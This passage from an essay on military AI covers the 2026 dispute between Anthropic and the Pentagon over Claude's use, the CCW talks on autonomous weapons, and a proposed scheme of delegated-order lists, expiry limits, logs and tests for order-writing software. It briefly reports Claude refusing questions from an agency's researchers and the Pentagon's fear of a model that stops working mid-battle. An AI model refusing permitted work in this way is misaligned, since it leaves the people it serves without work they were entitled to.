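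Neither of those exceptions covers software that advises a commander or directs a squad. Defence and security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications". If so, the dispute is about decision support as well as weapons. His account goes further than Anthropic's, and only the text of the terms could show which is right.

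On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar the company's products from its contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a California judge ruled for the company on the first, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

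The two courts applied different tests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, while the appeals court decided that the second requires only a reasonable finding of risk. The judges cited Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's account, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

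On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, and warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

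Meanwhile, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although CNBC reported that Anthropic's models had supported US operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic fears a model that attacks the wrong people, and the Pentagon fears one that stops working in the middle of a battle. A commander needs protection from both. A supplier's contract is a weak way to limit what software may command, because it binds only one company and the army can buy from another. Without such contract limits, though, only the law restricts the software. Directive 3000.09 doesn't stop software from sending unreviewed orders to soldiers, so an "any lawful use" contract would probably allow it.

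### International talks at the end of 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

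About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states, about 84 percent of the UN's members, had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, but a majority in the Assembly can't overrule an objection in Geneva.

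Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The talks have made some progress, as nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

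The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. A treaty might therefore ban autonomous drones but still allow software to choose a target and order a soldier to fire, because a person takes part. A state could get around a ban by putting a soldier at the end of an otherwise automatic process.

Two other efforts cover military AI more broadly, including decision support. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, produced a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. Neither text is binding. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the voluntary declaration, and the United States and China did not. The separate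 talks that might lead to binding rules do not cover decision support.

### A table of delegated orders

For now, most of the protection has to come from how an army sets up its software. Directive 3000.09 is a useful model, even though it covers only weapons. It requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions off. The Pentagon could apply these requirements to any software that sends orders to people, without requiring three senior officials to approve routine orders such as truck schedules.

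A brigade could start with a written list of the orders that software may send. Any order not on the list would need an officer's approval. The list might look like this:

| Order | Recipient | What the software may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take cover | Anyone near the predicted impact | Send at once | A sensor has detected an incoming round |
| Stop, mines ahead | Units and vehicles on that route | Send at once | The report has a known source and time |
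| Move a supply truck | Drivers behind the front | Send without review | Engineers checked the road within six hours, and the destination is already in use |
| Cross open ground | Squads | Draft only | The company commander has checked for mines and cover |
| Attack a building | Firing units | Draft only | An officer has examined recent evidence from outside the system |

The software may send an order by itself only when waiting is dangerous or a mistake would do little harm. The brigade also has to define each type of order by its possible consequences. If a language model sorted orders by their wording, it would group a routine truck delivery with an order to drive a truck to a ford under fire, which is far more dangerous.

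The other controls limit how the software uses this list. Each has a cost:

| Control | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written list of orders | Software gradually takes over decisions because nobody objects | Unlisted cases wait for an officer |
| Limits that expire | An old rule or map keeps producing orders | Staff have to renew them, even in a battle |
| Named issuing officer | Nobody answers for an order, and soldiers can't tell whether it is binding | Officers must know the rules they sign |
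| Reasons and uncertainty | The recipient can't spot a false assumption | Reading time, and more information on a captured tablet |
| A way to query or refuse | A soldier sees a danger but can't stop the order | Delays, and some mistaken refusals |
| Logs | Investigators can't find the cause of a mistake | Someone has to read and protect them |
| Tests with lost links and false data | The software first meets jamming or a decoy in battle | Staff time, repeated after every update |

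### How the controls work

An expiry time should reflect how quickly the facts change. Suppose a checked road has a 1 percent chance each hour of becoming unsafe. The chance that it has become unsafe is about 6 percent after six hours and 21 percent after 24. A six-hour limit requires four checks a day instead of one, which could be too many for a small team of engineers. The brigade might then allow automatic orders on only its two busiest roads.

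A September 2026 Pentagon memo lets officials issue time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems whose tests suggest low or manageable risk, and it requires a responsible owner for each approval hurdle, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers equipment and is meant to reduce delay, but time limits could also work for delegated orders. A commander could try automatic truck orders for a week, after which the permission would expire.

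Naming the officer who has authority over the rules gives the driver someone to call. Her authority should end when she hands over command or dies, and her replacement should have to sign the rules before the software can send more truck orders. This might stop deliveries for 20 minutes during a handover, but it would prevent the software from using a dead commander's rules to move people her successor doesn't know about.

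The software should explain its orders by copying facts from its inputs instead of composing an argument. A truck order might read: "Fuel for B Company, needed by 16:00. Road last checked 09:10. No drone coverage of the final 2 km." A driver can check each statement. A paragraph written by a language model might be easier to read but could contain a made-up reason. A 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, which hardly matters to a driver but is far too long for soldiers under mortar fire.

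A query button needs a rule for what happens if nobody replies. The safe default for a truck is usually to stay where it is, and for an attack it is not to fire. An army would also have to state in its regulations that soldiers may use the button, because a corporal who expects to be charged with disobedience will not press it. If drivers query 5 percent of 40 orders a day, the officer has two calls to answer. If they query 40 percent, she has 16 calls to answer and a good reason to switch off the automatic orders and find out what is wrong.

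A log should record the order, the inputs, the rule that allowed it, any query and the model version. The new Pentagon rule on AI-assisted development already requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk. Order logs need the same detail, because after monthly updates an investigator might otherwise test the wrong version. Storing the records costs little, but reading them takes a lot of staff time, so a headquarters could check 20 random orders a week along with every refusal.

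Testing is the most expensive control. Testers would cut the radio link just before the software sends an order, load last month's map, shift a drone's reported position by 2 km and place a decoy on a road. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area has to stop or get further input from its operator. A similar requirement could apply to order-writing software.

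Passing a few tests would prove little. If the software makes no serious mistake in 100 realistic tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 40 orders a day, that would mean about one bad order a day. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a mistake. If a new model arrives every 30 days, they must complete 100 runs a day. That is possible in a simulation but not with soldiers and trucks, and the simulation may leave out the conditions that cause mistakes.

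### Three orders

When a sensor detects an incoming round, the software sends the alarm to take cover at once, without giving a reason. The order is the company commander's, because he has told everyone in advance what the alarm means. It expires after ten minutes unless the sensor detects another round. Tablets can show the reason once the soldiers are under cover. The alarm also has to work without a link to headquarters, so the sensor should send it straight to nearby tablets. The hardest case is an enemy who fakes the signal to keep the squad under cover while he attacks, so the sergeant needs the authority to end the alarm. The software should also log the number of false alarms so that engineers can adjust the sensor.

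Suppose the brigade sends 40 orders a day to move supply trucks, and an officer needs three minutes to check each. Reviewing them all takes two hours. If 30 of the orders meet the conditions in the table, the software can send those without her review, and she needs only half an hour for the other ten. She can use the 90 minutes she saves to check new routes more closely.

If the driver finds fresh craters on the road, he stops, refuses the order and calls the named officer. If the link fails, he may finish the trip while the road check is still valid, but the software can't send him anywhere new. An enemy with a captured tablet could request fuel at an ambush site, so an officer must approve any destination that is new that day. The brigade can also limit the software to three trucks on one road until the first has arrived safely. This slows deliveries, but it prevents one bad map from sending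 a whole convoy into the same minefield.

When the target is a building, the software may collect evidence and draft the attack order, but an officer has to approve it. Before approving it, she examines a recent image and a list of schools and hospitals from a source other than the target file. The draft should show the date of every record and mark anything nobody has checked. Her approval expires after 30 minutes, or sooner if someone reports that people have entered the building. The firing unit sees her name and the date of the image, and can ask her to look again. If the unit loses contact with her before firing and can't confirm that the approval still stands, it holds fire. During exercises, testers can include a school that old records label as a military site and see whether she rejects the target.

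Ten minutes of checking does little harm if the building will still be there tomorrow, but it could get soldiers killed if the enemy inside is shooting at a platoon. An army can prepare for that by delegating the approval to someone closer to the fight. A captain who can see the building and hear the shooting may need only 20 seconds to decide. The software may have no record of a family hiding in the cellar, and the captain may not know about them either, but he can ask the platoon whether anyone has seen civilians go in.
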